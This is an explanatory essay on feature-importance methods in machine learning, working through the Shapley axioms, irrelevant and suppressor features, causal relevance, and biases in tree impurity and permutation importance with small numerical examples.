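# Axioms for feature-importance methods: irrelevant features, duplicated features and feature order, and how to test them

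## What feature-importance methods compute and what an axiom requires

A feature-importance method gives each feature a number for how much it matters. A feature is an input of a predictive model or a column of a dataset. In a table of house sales, the features might be floor area, number of rooms and year of construction, and the target, the quantity to predict, is the price. Medical researchers use importance scores to look for biomarkers associated with a disease, and engineers use them to check that a model relies on sensible inputs.

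Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, using a bike rental dataset with 731 observations and 12 features. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), which explained 90% of the variance in held-out data, and then ran two standard importance methods. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began among the top six features, but in different orders.

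Neither method had a bug. The two compute different quantities, and nobody knows the "true" importance of humidity, so there is no answer key. One way around this is to ask what any sensible score should do in general, and then to check which methods do it. A requirement of this kind is an axiom. Three of them come up again and again:

- An irrelevant feature gets a score of zero.
- If the data contain a feature and an exact copy of it, the method treats the two alike.
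- Rearranging the columns rearranges the scores in the same way and changes nothing else.

All three sound too obvious to argue about. Whether a given method has them depends on what it computes.

### Two steps: values for sets, then scores for features

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes two steps shared by most methods that work with any kind of model. First, a value function v assigns every set S of features a number v(S), which measures how much those features achieve together. For house prices, v(S) could be the share of the price variance that a model explains using only the features in S. Second, a rule turns all these values into one score for each feature.

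*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) splits the definition of v into two decisions, how to remove features and what to measure once they are gone. Features can be removed by retraining the model without them, setting them to zero, or filling them in with values from other rows. The measure can be something such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset. Any way of removing features can be combined with any measure and any rule. The paper fits 26 published methods into this scheme, including SHAP, which computes Shapley values (defined below), and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Methods with different names can therefore share a rule but give different results because they define v differently.

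Most rules use marginal contributions. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v when i is added to S. N is the set of all features. Many methods use one of three rules.

**The feature alone.** The score is v({i}), the value of the feature with no others present.

**Ablation.** The score is v(N) − v(N without i), the loss from removing the feature when all the others stay.

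**The Shapley value.** Add the features one at a time in some order and note what i adds when its turn comes. The score is the average over all possible orders. For n features the formula is

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

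Other rules exist, such as taking a feature's largest marginal contribution.

Suppose a model has two features, floor area and number of rooms, with these invented values: v(no features) = 0, v(area) = 0.5, v(rooms) = 0.3 and v(both) = 0.6. Alone, area scores 0.5 and rooms scores 0.3. Under ablation, area scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and rooms scores 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over the two possible orders. Area adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it scores 0.4. Rooms adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it scores 0.2.

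| Rule | Floor area | Rooms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Ablation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Large houses tend to have many rooms, so the two features overlap. The overlap here is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.2. The feature-alone rule counts it twice, ablation leaves it out, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two features.

Two features can also predict more together than either does alone. Ewald and colleagues give the standard example, in which two fair coins are tossed independently and the target is 1 exactly when the tosses differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the target, but the pair predicts it perfectly. With v = 0 for each toss and v = 1 for the pair, ablation gives each toss 1, the Shapley value gives each ½, and the feature-alone rule gives each 0, so someone who selected features using only that rule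 would discard both.

With two features, the Shapley value is the midpoint between the other two scores. With three or more, it also uses the subsets of intermediate size, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets in total, more than a million for n = 20. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features. For more features, software typically samples some of the feature orders or uses another shortcut.

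### Shapley's axioms and what they leave open

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s in cooperative game theory, where the members of N are players and v(S) is what a group S of them can earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For features, the four axioms are as follows.

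- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(no features).
- **Symmetry:** if features i and j add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- **Null player:** if feature i adds nothing to any set, it gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

We can assume that v(no features) = 0, because subtracting a constant from every v(S) doesn't change any marginal contribution (*Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, 2026).

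Shapley's theorem is that exactly one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all four axioms for every value function on a finite set of features. Sarpong and Commey sketch the short proof that no other rule does. It starts with a simple value function that equals some number c whenever S contains every feature in a particular set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T add nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them c divided by the size of T. Every value function is a sum of these simple functions in exactly one way, so additivity determines all the scores. In the house example, the simple functions have values of 0.5 for area, 0.3 for rooms and −0.2 for the pair. Each feature gets half of the −0.2, so area gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and rooms gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which matches the table.

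All four axioms are needed to single out one rule. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, assume that the scores add up to the total and note that dropping any one of the other three axioms allows other rules. Splitting the total equally (0.3 each for area and rooms) breaks only the null-player axiom. Scoring each feature by what it adds in one fixed order breaks only symmetry. With area first, area scores 0.5 and rooms 0.1, and with rooms first, both score 0.3. The feature-alone and ablation rules break only efficiency, since their scores in the table sum to 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.6.

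Any weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions gives a null feature zero, so the Shapley value is not the only rule that does this. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes, however, that such averages do not in general satisfy efficiency or symmetry.

The Shapley value can also be derived from axioms other than these four. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with one condition: if none of a player's marginal contributions falls when v changes, the player's score must not fall either. His version of symmetry is that relabelling the players relabels their scores in the same way, and Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* states Shapley's own axiom that way too. This symmetry makes the rule for computing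 scores from v order-invariant, but the finished method can still violate order invariance if the value function depends on the positions of the columns.

This limitation is general, because the theorem identifies a rule for a given v but doesn't determine which v to use. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where the prediction to explain is f(1, 1) = 1. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features outside S take the values of some reference input. With the reference (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature already equals its reference value, and the Shapley values are 0 and 1. The model, prediction and rule are the same in both cases, and all four axioms hold in both.

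Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list many such variants and conclude that their differences make the uniqueness result meaningless as a reason to trust any particular one. That is a little strong, since the theorem does settle the rule for a given v. But they are right that the axioms are about v, while users care about the model or the data. This matters a great deal for irrelevant features, because a column that the model ignores completely can still change v(S), depending on how v fills in the missing features, and then the null-player axiom does not apply to it.

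### One prediction or all of them, the model or the data

The value function also determines what the scores measure. A local score, often called an attribution, helps explain a single prediction, such as the price a model gave one house. A global score measures how much a feature matters across the whole dataset, such as how much floor area matters for predicting house prices in general. Kumar and colleagues contrast the value functions used for each. In the local case, v(N) is the model's output for the row being explained. In an early global version, v(S) is the share of variance that a linear regression on S explains.

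A feature that improves predictions on average can worsen them in a particular case. Harel and colleagues imagine predicting cancer from whether a person carries a lighter. Over a population the lighter is informative, because many people who carry one smoke. For a non-smoker who carries one, it pushes the prediction the wrong way, so its local contribution is negative. If the global value function is the average of the local ones, the global Shapley value is the average of the local Shapley values, because the Shapley value is linear. Positive and negative local values can cancel in that average, so a feature can have a global score of zero even when its local scores are large.

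Feature-importance scores can be meant to explain either a model or the data. An engineer debugging a model wants to know which features it uses, while a scientist uses the model only as a tool for learning about the world from the data. Harel and colleagues show that these two purposes can require different scores, using the example of a dataset that records a person's height in both centimetres and inches. If a model uses only one of the columns, a score of zero for the other describes the model correctly but misrepresents the world, since both columns carry the same information.

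Even the training procedure can change the answer. In another of their examples, two regression models learn from two identical features and make identical predictions. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, puts all the weight on one feature, while ridge regression, which penalises their squares, divides it equally. We therefore need to specify whether we are asking about the model or the data before we can ask whether duplicated features deserve equal scores.

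### Methods that skip the two steps

Some popular methods never score sets of features. Each split in a decision tree divides the data into purer groups. Tree impurity importance, a common built-in score for random forests, adds up the improvement in purity from all the splits that use a feature. Gradient methods measure how steeply the model's output changes as a feature changes slightly. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up these slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

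These methods also have axioms, stated directly in terms of the model. Sarpong and Commey's list for Integrated Gradients includes the requirements that a feature score zero if the model's output does not depend on it, and that two networks computing the same function give equal scores. They also report a failure of impurity-based tree scores, in which a feature's score can drop even though its marginal contributions all stay the same or grow.

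A method without a value function has no marginal contributions, so "null feature" is undefined for it. The three properties still make sense if we treat the method as a black box that takes a dataset or a model and returns scores.

### One counterexample is enough, and no number of passes is

Each of the three properties is a claim about every dataset and model to which a method applies, so a single counterexample disproves it. In the house example, the ablation scores add up to 0.4 but the total is 0.6, so ablation does not have the efficiency property, even if the sums agree on many other datasets. Ewald and colleagues prove many of their negative results this way, each with one small constructed case.

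Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a tester checks order invariance for the rule that credits each feature with what it adds in column order, but uses only datasets where v(both) is the sum of the two single values. Each feature then adds the same amount whether it comes first or second, so the rule passes every test. It fails on the house data, where swapping the columns changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.3. The earlier tests were correct, but they covered only datasets where the fault cannot appear. Because there are infinitely many possible datasets, no finite number of passes can rule out a fault on an untested one.

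A proof that a method satisfies an axiom covers every case at once because it follows from the method's formula. For example, a feature's ablation score is what the feature adds to the set of all the others. A null feature adds nothing to any set, so its ablation score is always zero.

A counterexample shows that a method lacks a property in general, but the method may still have it on a restricted class of cases, as the column-order rule does when features contribute separately. A proof applies to the formula, and the software may compute something slightly different. A program that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders still gives a null feature exactly zero, because that feature adds nothing in any order, but the program can violate symmetry. In the coin-toss example, a program that samples a single order gives 0 to whichever toss comes first and 1 to the other, although the exact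 scores are ½ and ½.

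## What counts as an irrelevant feature

To test whether a method gives irrelevant features a score of zero, we first have to define "irrelevant". Researchers use at least four definitions.

- An unused feature never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take.
- A null feature has a marginal contribution of zero to every set S, under a stated value function v.
- An independent feature has no statistical association with the target. If we learn its value and nothing else, the probabilities of the target's values stay the same.
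- A causally unrelated feature neither causes the target nor results from it, even indirectly, and has no common cause with it.

A feature can easily be irrelevant in one sense and important in another. Whether it is unused depends on the model, and whether it is null depends on the value function v. Independence depends on the data, and causal relations depend on the world that produced the data.

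### Unused features and null features

Sundararajan and Najmi call an unused feature a dummy and require that it get zero credit. If v(S) is the model's output with the missing features set to reference values, an unused feature is always null, because switching it between its real value and its reference value never changes the output. If v(S) is instead the output with the missing features filled in with values typical of rows that match on S, an unused feature can get credit because it is correlated with a used one.

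A feature can also be null even if the model uses it. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, the first feature is null when the reference is (1, 0).

Whether a model uses a feature does not determine whether that feature is informative about the target. If a model uses height in centimetres and ignores height in inches, the column in inches is still informative. An overfitted model may use a random customer number that has nothing to do with the target.

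### Independent features that improve predictions

In the coin-toss example, Y is 1 exactly when the two tosses differ, a function computer scientists call XOR. Each toss on its own is independent of Y. But if v measures how well a set of features predicts Y, neither toss is null, because adding one to the other raises v from 0 to 1.

Deleting any number of null features is safe, because removing one from any set of features leaves the set's value unchanged. But it is not safe to delete every feature that is independent of the target, as the example of the two tosses shows.

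A null feature need not be independent of the outcome either. Suppose 5% of people have a disease, and half the population carries a risk factor that raises the rate from 2% to 8%. The best guess for everyone is "healthy", whether or not we know who carries the risk factor, and it is right 95% of the time. If v is the accuracy of the best guess, the risk factor is null even though it quadruples the risk.

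In a different kind of example from Harel and colleagues, smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and doctors advise people with earaches to chew gum. Earaches have nothing to do with cancer. Suppose a researcher has data on gum chewing and earaches but not on smoking. Someone who chews gum without an earache probably has another reason to chew it, and smoking is a likely one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people smoke, half have earaches independently of smoking, and people chew gum exactly when they smoke or have an earache. Cancer affects 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. In the whole population, the cancer rate is 11% with or without an earache. Among gum chewers, it is 11% for those with an earache and 20% for those without, so a good model that has the gum column will use the earache column too.

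Chewing gum is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causal arrows pointing into it. Earaches and smoking are independent in general, but they are associated among people who chew gum, because a gum chewer without one of these causes is more likely to have the other.

### Suppressors

Colliders also explain suppressors, which are features that improve predictions by removing noise from another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) describe a minimal case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The target z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise independent of z. On its own, x₂ doesn't help predict z, but x₁ − x₂ equals z, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts z perfectly.

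Let v be the share of the variance of z that a linear regression explains. If the noise has the same variance as z, then v is ½ for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1 for the pair, so the Shapley values are ¾ for x₁ and ¼ for x₂. As the noise grows, x₁ alone explains less, and both Shapley values approach ½. Then x₂, which is pure noise, scores almost as high as x₁, the only column that contains any signal.

The noise in the two features doesn't have to be identical. For Gaussian noise with correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, Wilming and colleagues derive that the best possible classifier's weight on x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times its weight on x₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ twice s₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.6 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign.

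Suppressors are plausible in medicine. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a blood test for diabetes in which the patient ate breakfast despite being told not to. In their simplified formula, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is 125 for both a diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 units. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. Someone who saw only the resulting negative scores for carbohydrate might conclude that a large breakfast protects against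 the disease.

### Should a suppressor get zero?

Haufe and colleagues propose the statistical association property, which says that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the target. They argue that the usual purposes of importance scores depend on this. For example, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex only to remove its influence from another feature. An auditor would be wrong to read the high score as evidence that the model predicts performance from sex. A scientist looking for biomarkers gains little from a list that includes features with no relation to the disease.

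I find this convincing for suppressors, but the property, read literally, also forbids giving either coin toss in XOR any credit. This is awkward because Haufe and colleagues describe, as one hope for importance scores, finding diseases that depend on complex interactions between several genes. If such an interaction were as pure as XOR, each gene in it would be independent of the disease and would have to get zero importance.

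A correction that researchers use in practice has the same limitation. The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* replaces each weight in its prediction model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, this gives x₂ a score of zero because the output x₁ − x₂ = z does not vary with the noise. It also gives both coin tosses a score of zero, because the output of a perfect XOR model is uncorrelated with each toss.

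### Causally unrelated features

Coin tosses and suppressors are both independent of the target, but the tosses determine Y, while the noise in a sensor has no connection with z. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) bases its blood relation axiom on this difference. A feature must get a positive score if and only if it causes the target, directly or indirectly, the target causes it, directly or indirectly, or the two have a common ancestor in the causal graph. The coin tosses must therefore get positive scores, and earaches, sensor noise and breakfast must get zero. The graph includes unrecorded variables, so gum gets a positive score even if smoking, its common cause with cancer, was not recorded.

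Janssen and colleagues include common ancestors in the causal requirement because data alone often cannot rule them out. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, the variables have the same pattern of independence as if Z affected both X and Y, so an observer can't tell whether X is an indirect cause of Y or shares a cause with it.

A causally unrelated feature is independent of the target, at least when the data are a fair sample. If a survey recruited only gum chewers, earaches and cancer would be associated in its data. The reverse claim, that an independent feature is causally unrelated, requires an assumption called faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so. XOR violates faithfulness because each toss is a cause of Y but is independent of Y. Janssen and colleagues prove that their own method satisfies the axiom only for Gaussian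 data and only under faithfulness.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as a variation on XOR shows. In one world, x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. In another, x₁ and Y are the independent flips, and x₂ is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. In both worlds, (x₁, x₂, Y) takes the values (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), each with probability ¼. But x₁ is a cause of Y in the first world and causally unrelated to it in the second, so the axiom requires a positive score in the first and zero in the second. A method that uses only the data must give x₁ the same score in both, so it violates the axiom in one of them.

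Martin and Haufe avoid this problem by giving the method the causal graph. Their variant of the Shapley value measures how much a feature helps when an experimenter sets the other features by hand instead of observing them. A glucose reading set by hand would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. In the first coin world, x₁ still determines Y after an experimenter has fixed x₂, so its importance stays nonzero. They prove that every causally unrelated feature gets zero, which is half of the blood relation axiom. However, the user has to know the graph, and for real data that usually takes expert knowledge.

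The table compares the cases so far. Here v(S) is the share of the target's variance that the best possible model explains using S. "Unused" means unused by that model, unless the row names another one. The height row assumes a target that depends on height, such as body weight.

| Feature | Unused | Null | Independent of target | Causally unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss in XOR | no | no | yes | no |
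| Earache, with gum in the data | no | no | yes | yes |
| Column of pure sensor noise | no | no | yes | yes |
| Height in inches, for a model that uses only centimetres | yes | no | no | no |
| Random customer number, for an overfitted model | no | yes | yes | yes |

### Null implies zero, but does zero imply null?

Every marginal contribution of a null feature is zero, so its Shapley value is zero under any v. In practice, people often rely on the converse and conclude from a score of zero that the feature contributes nothing anywhere. The converse needs a separate proof.

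For the Shapley value, the converse holds whenever v never falls as features are added. Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues (2023), in *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method*, prove it for their own value function, and the argument works for any v of this kind:

1. Since v never falls, every marginal contribution of feature i is zero or positive.
2. The Shapley value multiplies each contribution by a weight that is positive for every S.
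3. Suppose i is not null. Then it makes a positive contribution d to some set, and its score is at least d times the weight of that set, which is more than zero.
4. So if the score is zero, i must be null.

A feature that isn't null can still have a tiny score. With 20 features, each set of nine others has a weight of 1/1,847,560, so a feature that contributes only when added to one such set has a score less than a millionth of that contribution. A test that treats small scores as zero would wrongly classify the feature as null.

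The second step fails for rules that ignore some feature sets. The feature-alone rule scores each coin toss in XOR zero, although neither is null. Ablation scores two identical columns zero, even if either alone predicts the target perfectly, because removing one loses nothing while the other remains. Scoring a feature by its largest marginal contribution does satisfy the converse when adding features never lowers v, because no contribution is then negative and the largest is zero only if all are zero.

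The first step fails when contributions can be negative. For example, suppose a model computes XOR, and we explain its output for the input (1, 1), using the reference (0, 0) for missing features. The value v is 0 for no features, 1 for either feature alone, and 0 for both. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are zero. But neither feature is null, and changing either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

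Whether v can fall when features are added depends on what it measures. Harel and colleagues require that a global v never fall, arguing that extra features can't reduce the information about the target, but they don't require this of a local v. The requirement is reasonable for the best possible model. But a model trained on a limited sample can do worse on new data when a useless column is added, and then a zero score no longer guarantees that the feature is null.

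### The same feature can be null under one value function and not another

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X², so X determines Y completely. The best-fitting straight line is still flat, so X is null if v is the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, set out to find a measure without such blind spots. It starts from the average amount by which learning X shifts the probabilities of Y:

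UD(X, Y) = Σₓ P(X = x) Σᵧ | P(Y = y given X = x) − P(Y = y) |.

The Berkelmans-Pries dependency divides this by UD(Y, Y), the largest shift that any variable could cause:

Dep(Y | X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y).

When Y is discrete, UD(Y, Y) = 2(1 − Σᵧ P(Y = y)²), which is 1 for a fair coin. If Y is constant, the denominator is zero and the dependency is undefined.

The dependency lies between 0 and 1. Berkelmans and colleagues prove that it is 0 exactly when X and Y are independent, and that applying a function to X never increases it. It is 1 when X determines Y, though they leave the proof open for a few unusual distributions. Pries and colleagues use the dependency as a value function, v(S) = Dep(Y | S), and take the Shapley values. Dropping a feature from a set amounts to applying a function to the set, so v never falls as features are added, and a feature with a Shapley value of 0 must be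 null. In the XOR example, each toss again scores ½.

A null feature under this v is always independent of Y, as the case of an empty S shows. But it can still carry information about Y that appears only in combination with other features. The following calculation adapts an example by Pries and colleagues. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, with these probabilities for Y:

| X₁ | X₂ | P(Y = 0) |
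|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

Overall, P(Y = 0) is ½, so UD(Y, Y) = 1. Averaging over X₂, P(Y = 0) is ½ for either value of X₁, so X₁ alone has a dependency of 0. Averaging over X₁, P(Y = 0) is ¼ when X₂ = 0 and ¾ when X₂ = 1. Both values differ from ½ by ¼, as do those of P(Y = 1), so X₂ alone has a dependency of ½. Given both bits, P(Y = 0) differs from ½ by 1/8 in two of the four rows and by 3/8 in the other two. The average difference is still ¼, so the dependency is still ½. Adding X₁ to the empty set or to X₂ doesn't change the dependency, so X₁ is null.

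Mutual information gives a different answer. It measures how much a set of features reduces the uncertainty about Y, in bits. Before we learn anything, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Knowing X₂ leaves 0.811 bits, and knowing both bits leaves 0.749, the average of 0.954 for a 3/8 chance and 0.544 for a 1/8 chance. So X₁ adds about 0.06 bits once X₂ is known, and it is not null. Two other common value functions disagree in the same way:

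| Value function | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkelmans-Pries dependency | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the best guess, minus ½ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of variance explained by the best model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.031 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.031 |

When X₂ = 0, learning X₁ moves P(Y = 0) from ¼ to either 3/8 or 1/8. One is closer to ½ and the other is farther away by the same amount, so the average distance from ½ stays the same. The dependency increases only if the extra information sometimes moves a probability past its overall value, which is ½ here. The best guess of Y doesn't change either, but 3/8 and 1/8 are very different odds for someone betting on Y.

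Pries and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest looking for a different distance measure or a conditional version of the dependency. In their example, X₁ is slightly informative by itself, so it isn't null and still gets a small positive score.

Mutual information is the strictest of the four standards in the table. If a feature adds no mutual information to any set S, learning its value never changes the probabilities of Y given S. The best prediction also stays the same, so the feature is null under the dependency, the accuracy of the best guess and the variance that the best model explains.

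## Why methods give credit to irrelevant features

The definitions above assume we know the exact probabilities. In practice we have a finite sample, and usually a model trained on it, so even a column of random numbers can get a positive score.

### Small samples make noise look informative

Pries and colleagues describe a case where their own method, which takes the Shapley values of the Berkelmans-Pries dependency, fails. Five features and a target each take one of ten values, independently and at random. None of the features helps predict the target, even in combination, so every score should be zero. But the five features have 100,000 possible combinations of values. In a sample of 1,000 rows, about 99% of the rows have a combination that occurs nowhere else in the sample, so the five values together almost always determine the target within the sample. The target's estimated dependency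 on all five features is therefore close to 1. The scores must add up to this total and the features are interchangeable, so each scores about 1/5.

The error arises because the method puts observed frequencies into a formula meant for probabilities. The true dependency is always 0, but with 1,000 rows the estimate averages about 0.13 for one feature, 0.4 for two and 0.9 for three. The error shrinks slowly as rows are added. Each feature still scores about 0.18 with 100,000 rows and about 0.08 with a million.

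One correction is to learn the relationship from some rows and measure v on others. A model that has memorised 1,000 rows of noise does no better than chance on new rows. Merging values into fewer bins also helps, but it can destroy real information.

People who build synthetic test data can avoid the problem by including every combination of values equally often, as Pries and colleagues do, instead of sampling at random. Features that should be independent are then exactly independent in the data. For three fair bits and 1,000 rows, each of the eight combinations appears exactly 125 times, whereas a random draw in their example gave counts from 109 to 136.

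### Noise wins splits in decision trees

A decision-tree algorithm tries the possible splits of the available features and keeps the one that makes the resulting groups purest. A binary feature has one possible split, a numeric feature with 120 distinct values has 119, and a feature with 20 unordered categories has up to 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287. Each split on a useless feature improves purity slightly by chance, and the best of many chance improvements tends to be larger than a single one, so the algorithm often chooses useless features that have many possible splits.

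Tree impurity importance adds up the improvements from a feature's splits, measured on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose those splits. No improvement can be negative, so chance gains never cancel out.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) ran the classic experiment in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They generated 120 rows with a coin-flip target and five irrelevant features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 repetitions, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) reports a similar experiment with 1,000 rows, in which all five irrelevant features got positive scores. It warns that screening features by such scores could rank gender below age only because age has more possible splits.

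Irrelevant features do get exactly zero importance in an idealised kind of random forest. Louppe and colleagues proved this in 2013, and Louppe's thesis, *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), gives the full argument. The features and target are categorical, and there are infinitely many rows and trees. Each node splits on a feature chosen at random from those not yet used above it, with one branch per value, until every feature has been used. A feature's importance is then its Shapley value, with mutual information as the value function, because the features above a node form a random set, like the features that come before a given one in a random order. Mutual information never falls when features are added, so by the earlier proof a feature scores zero exactly when it is null.

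Half of the result fails for ordinary random forests because they choose the best of several randomly drawn features at each node. An irrelevant feature still scores zero, but adding it can change the scores of other features. Suppose X₁ determines Y, X₂ is a slightly noisy copy of X₁, and each node chooses between two features. Every tree splits on X₁ first, which leaves nothing to explain, so X₂ scores zero although it is informative. If we add an irrelevant feature, the first node compares only X₂ and that feature in a third of the trees. Those trees split on X₂ first, which gives X₂ a positive score.

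With continuous features, an irrelevant feature's score may stay above zero even with infinite data. A theorem in *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) covers the following case. The target is Y = Z + noise, where Z is −1 or +1 with equal probability and the noise has variance 1, and X is an irrelevant continuous feature. A large tree splits on Z first and can't split on it again. If the tree keeps growing until each leaf contains only one target value, every later split uses X, and X gets credit for all the noise. As the sample grows, X's share of the total importance approaches one half.

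### Corrections for tree scores

Strobl and colleagues recommend a different kind of forest, which uses a statistical test of association to choose the feature for each split and trains each tree on a subsample drawn without replacement. In their experiment, this forest chose all five useless features equally rarely. When trained on the usual bootstrap samples, which can contain the same row several times, it still favoured features with many categories.

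Another approach keeps the random forest's trees but measures each tree's improvement in purity on its out-of-bag rows, which are the rows left out of the random sample used to train it. A split that looked good by chance has no systematic advantage on those rows. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, 2019) proposes a score of this type. It also proves a bound on the expected bias of the ordinary score, and this bias is larger for deep trees than for shallow ones.

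Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, estimate the bias and subtract it. Their forest can split on each feature or on a copy of it with the rows in random order. The copy has the same number of possible splits but no connection with the target, so any importance it gets is bias. The corrected score is the feature's importance minus the copy's. For an irrelevant feature, this score is symmetric around zero, so it is still positive about half the time.

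Li and Melikechi's correction is simpler. They add a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to each value of a categorical feature coded as integers. Nearly every row then has a distinct value, so all features have the same number of possible splits. They tested this on 200 rows with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, where five of each type were informative. With independent features and a linear target, the probability that a random informative feature outscored a random uninformative one rose from 0.80 to 0.94. On 51 real datasets, the added noise barely changed the prediction error.

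This correction makes the competition between features fairer, which helps with ranking them, but it still fails the requirement that irrelevant features get zero credit. Li and Melikechi prove that if all features are interchangeable, continuous and unrelated to the target, each gets an equal share of the total on average.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes a range of scores instead of a single number. Its pessimistic score penalises features whose importance is unstable, which reduces the credit given to uninformative features with many values.

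### Shuffling a column creates impossible rows

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error increases. A feature the model doesn't use always scores zero, because shuffling it changes no prediction. In Strobl and colleagues' experiment, permutation importance also averaged close to zero for all five useless features, although the scores varied more from run to run for features with more categories.

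When features are correlated, shuffling the values of one can produce combinations that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a dataset with gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. The training data contains no such people, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates.

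Their simplest simulation has y = x₁ + noise and a second feature, x₂, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁ but no effect of its own. Since x₂ predicts y through x₁, it is not independent of the target. But it adds nothing once x₁ is known, and Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call such a feature conditionally null. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. The error enters as follows:

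1. The data lie near the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ are both low or both high. There are almost no points with high x₁ and low x₂.
2. For a point in this empty corner, some trees use training points where both features are high, and others use points where both are low.
3. The forest's prediction therefore depends on x₂ in the corner, although the true function does not.
4. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into the empty corners. The predictions change, the error rises, and x₂ gets a positive score.

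The fault is in the combination of a flexible model and correlated features. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance of feature j on the training data is

2 bⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

where bⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. The correlation with other features doesn't appear in the formula, except through its effect on the fitted coefficient.

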